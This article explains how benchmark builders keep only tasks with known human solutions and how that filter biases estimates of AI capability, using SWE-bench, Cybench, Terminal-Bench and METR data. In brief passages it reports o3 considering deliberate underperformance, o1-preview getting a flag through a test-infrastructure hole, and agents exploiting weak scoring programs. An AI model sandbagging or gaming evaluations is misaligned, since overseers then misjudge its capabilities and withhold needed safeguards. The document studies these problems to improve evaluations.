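# Keeping only the benchmark tasks that humans have solved, and what this does to estimates of AI capability

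## What does it mean to keep only tasks that humans have solved?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Older benchmarks consist mostly of questions with fixed answers, while newer ones often test *agents*: language models that can run commands, look at the output and continue until they finish a task or give up. These tasks are easy to set up badly. A file may be missing, the instructions may omit something the solver needs, or the scoring program may reject good work. Many benchmark builders therefore keep a task only if they have evidence that a human can complete it. This step is a *known-solution filter*. It removes broken tasks, but it can also remove sound tasks that were too hard for the people who checked them, in which case the score covers only problems those people could solve.

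### One task and its parts

MOTP is a challenge from HKCert, a hacking competition in Hong Kong. Players in such competitions attack a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) packaged MOTP and 39 other competition challenges as tasks for agents.

The *instruction* is to capture the flag on a named server, and it comes with a list of starter files. The *environment* is a Linux machine that holds a copy of a website's code, and a separate server that runs the site. The copy contains a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is only on the running site. The code for the login page exposes a username and password (both "admin"). The site also requires a one-time password, but the code that checks it compares values so loosely that it accepts a bare "true". An agent that notices both flaws can log in and read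 the flag. The *scoring program* awards 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else.

The remaining part is the *reference solution*, which comes from the task's author or source. The builders run it to show that the scoring program accepts at least one answer. HKCert released no write-up for MOTP, but Zhang and colleagues added a solution script to the task, as they did for every task in Cybench. The script reproduces the attack as far as automation allows and prints the flag, which is then automatically checked against the correct one.

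An *agentic task* is a goal that an agent must reach by acting in an environment, with a program that scores the outcome. Any of these parts can fail. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audits the production record of a benchmark of command-line tasks and separates a task's difficulty from whether anyone could pass it. A task is *feasible* if a solver can reach a correct solution from the information given and the scoring program accepts that solution. Both conditions matter because some evidence bears on only one of them.

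### What the scores are for

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading AI developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to determine which safeguards their systems need. In outline, the developer runs the tests, compares the results with a level described in its policy, and applies the safeguards tied to that level. If the system falls clearly short, the developer may *rule out the capability*, concluding that the system lacks it and doesn't need those safeguards.

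Tests of ordinary work can be used to assess catastrophic risk. In SWE-bench, for example, agents try to resolve bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as one of several evaluations that the company then used to track the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. An agent scores zero on an impossible task even if it has the skill being tested. If enough of the tasks are impossible, a developer could conclude that a system lacks a capability it has.

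### Four kinds of evidence that a task can be done

The weakest evidence is annotators' judgement that a task looks fair. For SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI hired software developers to read each task and rate whether the problem description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The developers did not solve the tasks. They also estimated how long a fix would take, but these estimates assumed that the person fixing it could work out the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to succeed less than 100% of the time. A careful reader can spot a missing requirement but may overlook a defect that only an attempt would expose, and their approval doesn't show that anyone starting from the description would find the fix.

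A working solution from the task's author is stronger evidence that a task can be solved, because it shows that the software runs and that the scoring program accepts at least one answer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 as having an instruction, a containerised environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. But the reference solution has to be run to confirm that it works. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, and in the record they examined, there were 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed. For 14 of those, the author's own solution failed too.

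A passing reference solution is weak evidence that a solver could find the answer. Whoever wrote the task already knows the answer, and may have put a detail into the solution that is missing from the instructions. The reference solution also tests only one route, so a scoring program that accepts it may still reject other correct answers.

A solution from the problem's original setting is stronger evidence that people can find the answer, because the solver didn't know it beforehand. For example, a team captured the flag during the competition, or a programmer fixed the bug and the project's maintainers merged the fix. But the benchmark uses a copy of the problem, which can lack things the original solver had.

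A task can have an accepted human solution even when a solver cannot reach the answer from what they are given, as one SWE-bench task shows. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The programmer who resolved the report made the function warn that the setting was obsolete, and the accompanying test requires that warning word for word. The report does not ask for a warning, and the wording came from a discussion that the agent cannot read. The reference solution passed, but OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent.

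Background knowledge also matters in less extreme cases. When METR, the evaluation organisation behind the study by Kwa and colleagues, gave outside contractors issues from one of its own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. A merged fix is evidence that a maintainer could solve the issue, but an AI agent usually lacks the maintainer's background knowledge, as the contractors did.

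Competition challenges have the opposite weakness, which is that the benchmark's copy may not run. Zhang and colleagues found that many published challenges cannot be built or solved as they stand, because they depend on several servers and files. A solve during the competition therefore doesn't show that the repackaged version given to the agent works. A reference solution does show this, but it is weaker evidence that people can find the answer, so the ranking from weak to strong is not strict.

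A task can count as solved by humans when an independent tester succeeds at it under the agent's conditions, with the same instruction, environment and scoring program. METR calls a tester whose attempt it times a *baseliner*, and for its longer tasks it had baseliners work on the platform that runs its agents. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) used testers for a benchmark of visual puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. It kept a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two members of the public had solved it. The testers used an interface made for people, so their conditions were close to the agent's but not identical.

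A tester's success shows that a task is feasible, at least for someone with that tester's skills, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is infeasible. Kwa and colleagues report that many of their baseliners' failures seemed to come from missing expertise or from giving up for unclear reasons, and that the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon a task and move on. Time limits can also make people fail feasible tasks. In the tests for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an interactive successor to the grid puzzles, the organisers prompted participants to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. An environment that nobody solves in such a session might be broken, or it might need more time.

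Each of the four kinds of evidence supports a task's feasibility when present, but its absence does not establish that the task is impossible. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues classified 21 of their 125 unpassed tasks as having uncertified solvability, because the record did not establish whether they could be solved. A filter that strictly requires a known solution would discard all 21.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires that a task be solvable "if and only if" the agent has the capability under test. Keeping only tasks that humans have solved is meant to ensure the "if" part, that an agent with the capability can solve the task. It does not ensure the "only if" part, which fails when an agent can use a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues recount that OpenAI once gave its model o1-preview a broken hacking task, and the model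 still obtained the flag through a hole in the test infrastructure, so even an agent's success does not guarantee that the intended task was feasible. Some builders run an empty submission as a basic control, since a scoring program that passes it is faulty. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing succeeded 38% of the time, because some of the requests were impossible by design and the scoring program counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

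### Where the filter enters

Often, most of the filtering happens long before any final inspection in which someone tries the finished tasks and throws out the bad ones.

The restriction to solved tasks can start with the choice of source. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. This excluded any issue that nobody had fixed, however clearly its reporter had described it. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) lists this rule as a standard stage in building such benchmarks. Larger collections also draw on pull requests; *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) began with 29.5 million and ended with 32,079 tasks. For Cybench,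 Zhang and colleagues scored competitions partly on whether the organisers had published solutions and how complete these were, which favours challenges with a documented answer.

During construction, the builders run the known solution. Jimenez and colleagues ran each project's tests before and after applying the human fix, and required at least one test to change from failing to passing. They also dropped cases in which the software would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks. The merged fix was therefore both a solution from the original setting and the reference solution. Cybench's scripts and Terminal-Bench's reference solutions also belong to this stage.

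*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) lists four steps in making SWE-bench Verified, and manual annotation is the last. Every task already had a human solution before the annotators saw it, and they could remove tasks but not add unsolved ones. Because of where Jimenez and colleagues looked for tasks, the benchmark would contain no unsolved problems even if OpenAI had skipped the screening. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, by contrast, were largely new, and only their authors knew the rules. Screening then kept only the puzzles that other people had solved. There was less evidence that people could solve the puzzles in its predecessor. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tested the original private puzzles and between them solved all of them.

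The filter can also affect tasks that stay in the benchmark, when their human times are calculated only from successful attempts. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For most tasks, Kwa and colleagues set this length by averaging the times of successful human baselines, excluding failed ones. Cybench grades difficulty by *first solve time*, the time it took the first human team to solve the task in the competition.

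The table classifies five benchmarks by their main evidence and by the stages at which human success, or a judgement about it, affects what they contain or measure.

| Benchmark | Evidence that the tasks can be done | Where the filter enters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Solved in the original setting; reference solution; judged fair by annotators | Source, construction, screening |
| Cybench | Solved in competition; reference solution | Source, construction, human times |
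| METR's suites | Completed by at least one human; timed baselines for most tasks | Screening, human times |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solved by at least two independent testers | Screening |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Reference solution; human verification | Construction, screening |

Two of the entries cover more than one kind of evidence. METR confirmed that a human had completed every task, but Kwa and colleagues add that many of those attempts came from in-house staff or followed a different method, so some tasks have no independent human success under the agent's conditions. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes Terminal-Bench's tasks as "human-verified", which is looser still. A person can verify a task by reading it, running the author's solution or solving it afresh, and only the last shows that somebody without the answer could find it.

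## Why do benchmark builders insist on a known solution?

Builders ask for a known solution because a failed attempt is weak evidence on its own. When no system passes a task, its score is zero whether the task is hard, ambiguous, broken or wrongly scored. For example, two tasks submitted to Terminal-Bench 3, the newest version of the command-line benchmark, both score 0%. Agents made 33 attempts at one of them, iron-codex, without an honest pass, although the author's own solution passes and the machines mostly worked. The median failed attempt produced 275,373 tokens (fragments of text). Agents also failed all 18 attempts at the other task, pipeline-tied-weights, but the infrastructure broke down each time before the agent had done any substantive work, so only the iron-codex score is evidence about what agents can do.

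### Ways to score zero

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, advises builders to read the logs of failed attempts and work out whether the agent failed because the task is hard or because it is unfair. Some submissions he saw tested for a particular software library that the instructions never mentioned. In another case, GPT-5 opened a text editor it could not operate and got stuck, which is a real weakness but probably not the one the task was meant to measure.

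Such faults can change published scores substantially. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task suites, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict scoring on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce raised performance on a hacking evaluation by 10% by installing missing Python packages.

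Kirgis and colleagues also checked all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench by hand and judged 25 of them flawed. In several, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy failed. But people who check by hand don't always agree. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 of the same tasks, and only 20 tasks appeared on both lists. GPT-5, given the logs and a set of criteria, flagged 35.

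Running a known solution tests for less, but the result is clearer. An impossible task breaks the "if and only if" rule that Zhu and colleagues set for tasks. A scoring program that rejects good work breaks their rule for scoring, that a positive score should be equivalent to succeeding at the task. A reference solution that passes is a partial check on both. It doesn't rule out zeros that come from the model's own conduct, such as refusing to attempt the task or deliberately underperforming, which OpenAI's o3 considered in its reasoning during one test.

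### Why broken tasks pile up among the failures

A few broken tasks might seem tolerable in a large benchmark. The trouble is that they collect among the failures, which is where people look for the limits of a system's ability. Suppose that a share $b$ of the tasks is impossible and that a system fails a share $h$ of the sound ones. The impossible tasks then make up

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)h}$$

of everything the system fails. If one task in ten is impossible and the system fails half of the sound tasks, 18% of its failures are on impossible tasks. A better system that fails only 5% of the sound tasks meets the same impossible ones, and they now account for 69% of its failures. The more capable the system, the less its remaining failures reveal about its limits.

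OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, a little over a quarter of the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, they found flaws serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible. All 138 tasks had a merged human fix and had already passed a human screening.

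Builders can make the problem worse by selecting for difficulty. In its call for contributions to version 3, the Terminal-Bench team asked for tasks "well beyond the current frontier of model ability" and aimed for a solve rate of at most 30% for the best models at release. The best models score about 34% on the 74 tasks in the first release, close to that target. A new benchmark needs to leave room for models to improve. But a missing file lowers the pass rate as effectively as a hard problem does and takes much less skill to produce, so a builder who selects on pass rate alone will favour broken tasks.

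### Why underestimating is the costlier error

If a test makes a system look more dangerous than it is, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards or delays a release, which costs money and inconveniences legitimate users. If the test makes the system look less dangerous than it is, the developer may release it without the safeguards that its policy requires for that capability, and other people bear the harm. The developer is also less likely to notice this second error, because a surprisingly high score on a hacking test is a reason to read the logs and a reassuringly low one is not.

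Impossible tasks always lower scores, which is why OpenAI wrote in 2024 that they led SWE-bench to underestimate models "systematically". Repeating the test doesn't correct the error. For example, a policy might require safeguards once a system solves 60% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. If 30 of those tasks are impossible, a system that can solve 80% of the other 70 scores only 56%, so the policy doesn't require safeguards for it.

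A real benchmark shows similar effects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had gone through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to break it before release. One task failed agents for altering a database file in any way, although its instructions didn't forbid this. After repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, because agents had often been producing valid solutions that the scoring program didn't recognise.

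Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). That stability is useful for choosing between products, but a safety policy usually compares a system's score with a fixed level, so changes in the score matter even if the ranking stays the same. The gains were also uneven. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were rated hard, and the two weakest agents did slightly worse after the repairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained far more than expected from the general trend. Broken hard tasks therefore led to the largest underestimates for strong systems, where dangerous capability evaluations matter most.

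Some defects can raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Yet the best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must be passing some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers found this defect in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A known solution can't expose such tests, because they accept the correct answer too, so builders need other controls to find them.

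### An audit of 125 unpassed tasks

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to find out what lies behind a set of zeros. They used the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, which covers rejected submissions as well as accepted tasks: 1,081 pull requests, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, at a logged cost of $105,933. In 21,219 of the trials an agent attempted a task in the ordinary way. The others were controls:

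- In 1,605 trials the builders ran the author's reference solution.
- In 1,309 trials they submitted nothing.
- In 4,668 trials they told an agent to pass by any available route, to see what the scoring program could be tricked into accepting.

An honest pass is a pass in an ordinary trial, and 125 tasks had none. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a fixed sequence of checks on each of these tasks and gave it the first label that fitted.

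1. If the reference solution fails, the task has a broken reference solution (14 tasks).
2. If infrastructure failures make up at least half of the failed ordinary trials, the task is infrastructure-limited (8 tasks).
3. If there is strict evidence that an agent can pass by bypassing the scoring program, the task is passable only by exploit (4 tasks).
4. If the reference solution ran at least once and passed every time, the task is a certified-unsolved candidate (78 tasks).
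5. Any task left over has uncertified solvability (21 tasks).

For the bypass check, the auditors required strict evidence, meaning a surviving file or other artefact that defeats the scoring program's check and that they could identify without relying on the score. A suspicious gap between honest and cheating trials wasn't enough, so the count of 4 is probably too low.

According to these labels, 26 of the 125 zeros have an identified cause other than difficulty, and another 21 have no adequate explanation. Treating all 125 as things agents can't do would therefore be wrong, or at least unjustified, for 47 of them (38%).

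The labels were fairly robust when the auditors tested them. Moving the infrastructure threshold to nearby values changed the label of one to three tasks. A panel of automated judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested trials, but its majority matched the human labels on only 41. Individual labels are therefore less reliable than the overall split.

Certification also has limits. It depends on a single run of the reference solution for 53 of the 78 candidates, and on two or more runs for the other 25. One run can't show whether a task behaves the same way each time. And certification doesn't establish that agents failed at the problem the task author had in mind, since some spent most of their effort on installing software and other preliminaries.

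### Why the pass rate cannot do the sorting

The audit's data on rejected submissions suggests that broken tasks have no recognisable pass rate that would let builders find them without a known solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at 555 pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging, and compared the main reason for each rejection with how often agents had honestly passed the task.

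| Main reason for rejection | Mean honest pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 0.64 |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 0.45 |
| Scoring program open to cheating | 0.41 |
| Broken or inconsistent from run to run | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 0.17 |
| Scoring program fitted too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 0.10 |

The pass rate identifies easy tasks, but it is little help in separating ambiguous, broken and demanding tasks, which all have similarly low rates. Tasks in the lowest category are both defective and hard. Agents pass some seriously faulty tasks in the middle of the table fairly often, so a builder who inspected only the tasks that no agent passed would miss them.

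The rejected tasks were not mostly trivial, either. Of the 349 rejected pull requests that reached agent trials, about 42% had a pass rate of 0.2 or less, and only about 31% had a pass rate above 0.5.

A language model read each review thread once and assigned it one main reason, although a task can have several faults. The difference between 0.17 and 0.18 is therefore not meaningful. The gap between the easy tasks and the bottom three rows is large enough that it would probably remain if some labels were wrong.

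Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also tried a finer measure of difficulty, the fewest tokens used in any legitimate pass. Among tasks that agents had solved at least once, the median was 24,829 for those they rarely passed and 12,388 for those they passed often. In a random pair with one task from each group, the rarely passed task has the higher count 75% of the time. This measure gives builders some information about difficulty beyond the pass rate, but it can't be computed for a task that agents have never solved.

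### Solved by its author, or by someone else

The evidence for the 78 certified candidates comes from people who knew the answer. In Bercovich's example of what can go wrong, an author plants typing errors in a set of invoices, then writes a solution whose cleaning method catches exactly those errors. Another equally reasonable method might miss some of them, and the instructions would not specify which to use. Bercovich therefore wants a reference solution to run commands that uncover the fault before it applies the fix.

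An independent tester who starts from the instructions would expose that kind of gap. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues report no independent solution for any of the 125 tasks, and they note that the repeated runs on 25 of them show only that the author's own solution works consistently. In the audit, a "certified" task is one that its author has solved. It is hard to judge from Terminal-Bench alone how much this matters, but the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified all had working reference solutions.

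The author's solution can also be a poor guide to how much time a solver needs. Buchanan and colleagues set a "feasibility floor" for time and memory. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the scoring program use, or to the nearest setting consistent with the author's original proposal. Someone who doesn't know the answer has to explore first, and may need far more time than that. Over half of the failed trials on the repaired benchmark ended at the time limit. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, agents solved more tasks, and few timeouts remained except among the small models.

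Reference solutions can also stop working. Twelve of the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 broke after release because a software package, website or online service they relied on had changed. Buchanan and colleagues therefore built a check that reruns the reference solution whenever a maintainer asks or someone proposes a change to the task.

### The 21 tasks without a verdict

According to the published counts, the reference solution has at least one recorded pass for 85 of the 125 tasks. Removing the tasks in which infrastructure failures dominated or a bypass was proven from those 85 leaves exactly the 78 certified candidates, so none of the 21 tasks with uncertified solvability can have a recorded pass. They have no recorded failure either, or they would have been labelled as broken at the start. Apparently nobody ran their reference solutions to a usable result.

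The 21 tasks without controls lack records, and some of them could easily be sound. Where the reference solutions did run, about 85 passed and 14 failed. If the 21 tasks are similar, around 18 of them have a working solution. The true number may be lower, since authors may have abandoned some of these tasks early. A strict filter would discard the tasks that have working solutions along with the rest.

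Stricter filters would discard more tasks. Of the 125 tasks, requiring two passing runs along with the other checks leaves 25, and requiring an independent solution leaves none. Stricter filters give more confidence in the tasks they keep, but they don't show that the discarded tasks were defective. No agent has honestly passed any of the 125 tasks.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues would keep the 21 tasks as unresolved until there is better evidence, neither counting them as hard nor dismissing them. The next step is easy for most of them, since someone only has to run the task author's solution. The auditors also propose an experiment, not yet carried out, that would give agents increasingly large hints while keeping everything else fixed. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the instructions probably left something out, but if agents need a lot of guidance, the difficulty is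 more likely to be real. Neither step helps with a problem that its author can't solve either, so a benchmark built on open problems has to show in some other way that its scoring is sound.

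## How does the filter change the difficulty distribution and the score?

The score on the tasks that pass a known-solution filter can be misleading even if the filter removes every broken task, because it usually removes some hard but sound tasks too. Statisticians call this loss of part of a distribution *truncation*. Its effect on a model's score depends on whether the model struggles with the same tasks as the people whose solutions the benchmark builder requires.

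### The bias as a covariance

Each feasible task that a builder might have included has a probability $p$ that the model solves it and a probability $k$ that the filter keeps it. If all these tasks counted equally, the model's expected score would be the average of $p$, written $E[p]$.

The filtered benchmark contains more of the tasks with a high $k$. From a large pool of $N$ feasible tasks, the filter keeps about $N \cdot E[k]$, and the model solves about $N \cdot E[pk]$ of those. Its score on the kept tasks is therefore $E[pk]/E[k]$. The covariance of $p$ and $k$, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is $E[pk] - E[p]E[k]$. The bias is then

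$$\frac{E[pk]}{E[k]} - E[p] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,k)}{E[k]}.$$

If models tend to do worse on the tasks that people fail, the covariance is positive and the filtered score is too high. If they tend to do better on those tasks, the covariance is negative and the filtered score is too low. If $p$ and $k$ are uncorrelated, the filter causes no bias, even when it discards most of the tasks. The formula assumes that the builder chooses which tasks to keep without looking at the model's own attempts.

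### An example with 100 candidates

Suppose a benchmark builder has 100 candidate tasks and hires testers to try them. The numbers below are invented, but the rates at which tasks are kept can be calculated for a real benchmark from OpenAI's annotations of SWE-bench.

| Group | Candidates | Model's success rate | Share kept | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 60% | 95% | 47.5 |
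| Hard | 20 | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Beyond the testers | 10 | 5% | 0% | 0 |

On average, the model solves 30 ordinary tasks, 4 hard ones and 0.5 from the last group. Its raw score is 34.5%, and its score on the 80 feasible tasks is 43.1%. After filtering, it solves 30.1 of the 55.5 remaining tasks, or 54.2%. The broken tasks made the raw score 8.6 percentage points too low, and the filter makes the new score 11.1 points too high. The covariance formula gives the same 11.1-point bias when the covariance, 0.077, is divided by the share of feasible tasks that the filter keeps, 69.4%.

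The filter shifts the mix toward easier tasks. Ordinary tasks rise from 62.5% of the feasible pool to 86% of the filtered benchmark, hard tasks fall from 25% to 14%, and the tasks the testers couldn't solve disappear.

Suppose a newer model solves 50% of the tasks that the testers could not solve and is otherwise unchanged. Its score on the feasible tasks rises to 48.8%, but its filtered score is still 54.2%. A developer looking only at the filtered score would see no improvement, although the model has become ten times as likely to solve the hardest tasks.

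The bias has also shrunk, to 5.5 points. If the model's success rate on the last group rose above about 94%, the filtered score would be too low instead of too high. The same benchmark can therefore overestimate a weak system and underestimate a strong one.

### Why a larger benchmark has the same bias

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when the people who respond differ from those who don't. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) uses a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

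$$\text{error of the sample average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $n$ is the sample size, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. This is the covariance formula in another form. In the example of 100 candidates, $\rho$ is about 0.75, the square root is 0.66 and $\sigma$ is 0.22, which again gives an error of 11.1 points.

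If the builder doubles the candidate pool and filters it the same way, none of the three terms changes. The bias stays at 11 points, but the usual margin of error shrinks, so the benchmark appears more precise. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) cites Meng's summary of this effect, which is that more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

Meng also proposed an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. In the example, this is about four tasks. The model's success rate has a standard deviation of 22 points across the feasible tasks, so the average of four randomly chosen tasks would typically be wrong by about 11 points. This assumes that repeated runs have established the success rate on each task precisely.

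Researchers can calculate $\rho$ for a vaccination survey if they know the true vaccination rate from another source. Benchmark builders don't know how a model would score on every feasible task, but they can run the model on the tasks they exclude and compare the results with those on the tasks they keep.

*RealSWE* (2026) selected 381 tasks from a pool of 1,229 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, mainly by whether each task contained the required categories of information, and compared them with the 848 excluded tasks. The selected tasks were not easier for models, did not require smaller code changes and were not more concentrated in a few projects.

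That is good evidence that this selection step didn't inflate scores. But every task in the pool already had a human solution, so the comparison could not detect bias from the earlier requirement that someone had fixed the issue. The check is also harder to interpret for a filter that removes broken tasks, because any model would fail some of the excluded tasks, however capable it was.

### Do models find hard what people find hard?

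Kwa and colleagues found a strong negative relationship between the time a software task took humans and the average success rate of the models they tested ($R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A filter that removes long tasks from a similar pool would therefore raise the score. But the times for 148 of the 169 tasks come from human baselines, and METR's researchers estimated the other 21, so the result provides little direct evidence about how models perform on tasks that people failed.

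The relationship between task length and success is much weaker for a broader range of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. At the average success rate of 60%, a task that took a human ten times as long had a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower. In about half of the job families, the relationship was not statistically significant.

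How much the filter raises a model's score depends on how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of one-hour and ten-hour tasks, a model succeeds on 60% of the one-hour tasks, and the filter removes all the ten-hour tasks. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, the model would succeed on about 53% of the ten-hour tasks, so the filter would raise its score by about 3 points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a much steeper average slope for METR's software and research tasks. With that slope, the model would succeed on only about 17% of the ten-hour tasks, so the filter would raise its score by over 21 points.

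Part of this difference may come from how the two groups measured time. Mertens and colleagues used workers' own estimates, and errors in those estimates would make the relationship look flatter. METR timed people on most of its tasks but used only successful attempts, which introduces a different bias.

METR also found large differences between benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, which contains competitive programming problems, model success depended strongly on how long the problems took humans. On SWE-Lancer, which contains freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was not significantly related to the success of OpenAI's o1. The relationship can also change as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time appeared to be a strong predictor of success for GPT-4 Turbo but a weak one for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR warned that the GPQA data were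 noisy, but if the pattern is real, the filter would inflate the older model's score more than the newer one's.

Other measures of human difficulty agree even less with how hard tasks are for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, and compared these estimates with measures such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. Most correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, but the correlation with answer length was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

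A negative correlation suggests that a filter could make models look worse, but answer length is a crude proxy for whether a person would fail. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it gave the same six cognitive tests to children and to models that process images and text. Mostly the same tests were harder for both groups. Within a test, the correlations between what was hard for children and what was hard for models were positive but small. For example, mentally rotating flat shapes was easier than rotating three-dimensional ones for children, but harder for models.

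The covariance is therefore probably positive when a benchmark mixes short and long software tasks, and may be close to zero when the tasks are of one kind and similar length. There is less evidence of a negative covariance across any whole benchmark, although it could become negative as systems get better at tasks that people can't do.

Some builders also filter in the opposite direction. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored too highly to be told apart. It grouped the tasks into simulated workplaces and kept the ten whose hardest tasks had the lowest average scores from three models. For those three models, this selection makes the covariance between success and being kept negative, which lowers their scores. A known-solution filter on the same pool might raise them. Without measuring both effects, a builder has no reason to expect them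 to cancel out.

### How the number of testers sets the cut

The share of hard tasks that the filter keeps depends partly on how much effort the builder puts into testing. Suppose each tester has a probability $q$ of solving a task, and the builder keeps the task if at least one of $n$ testers solves it. If the testers succeed or fail independently, the chance that the task survives is

$$k = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

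If a task is kept when at least one tester solves it, a task that each tester solves with probability 0.2 is kept 20% of the time with one tester, 49% with three and 67% with five. The table compares this task with an easier one and a much harder one, and includes a stricter rule that two of the five testers must succeed.

| Chance that each tester solves the task | Kept with one tester | One of three must succeed | One of five must succeed | Two of five must succeed |
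|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 26% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding testers changes the model's score even though the model and the candidate tasks stay the same. In the example of 100 candidates, suppose each tester solves an ordinary task with probability 0.95, a hard task with probability 0.2, and a task from the last group with probability 0. The original model's filtered score is 56.9% with one tester per task, 53.5% with three, and 51.5% with five, because more hard tasks pass the filter as testers are added.

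Hiring more of the same testers can't remove the bias completely. With an unlimited number, the score would fall to 48.6%, still 5.5 points above the score on all feasible tasks. To include any of the last ten tasks, the builder would need to find testers with different skills or give testers more time.

The calculation also assumes that testers' failures are independent. If only one person in five has the skill a task requires, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen people has it. Five colleagues with the same training might all lack it, and giving one person five attempts might help very little. A benchmark builder who hires from a narrow pool therefore gets less benefit from each additional tester.

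ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people solved, so a puzzle's chance of entering the benchmark can depend on how many people tried it as well as on how hard it is. Chollet and colleagues report that between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle. A puzzle that each person solves with probability 0.2 would have a 4% chance of passing with two testers and a 62% chance with ten.

### What reweighting can restore

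If the benchmark's builder knows the probability $k$ that each task would pass the filter, a standard correction is to weight each kept task by $1/k$, so that it also represents similar tasks that were removed.

In the original example, each ordinary task would count 1.05 times and each hard task 2.5 times, so that the 47.5 ordinary tasks represent all 50 and the 8 hard tasks represent all 20. The reweighted score is 34 out of 70, or 48.6%. This is the correct average for the ordinary and hard tasks, but it is still too high for the whole feasible pool, because the benchmark contains no tasks from the last group to reweight.

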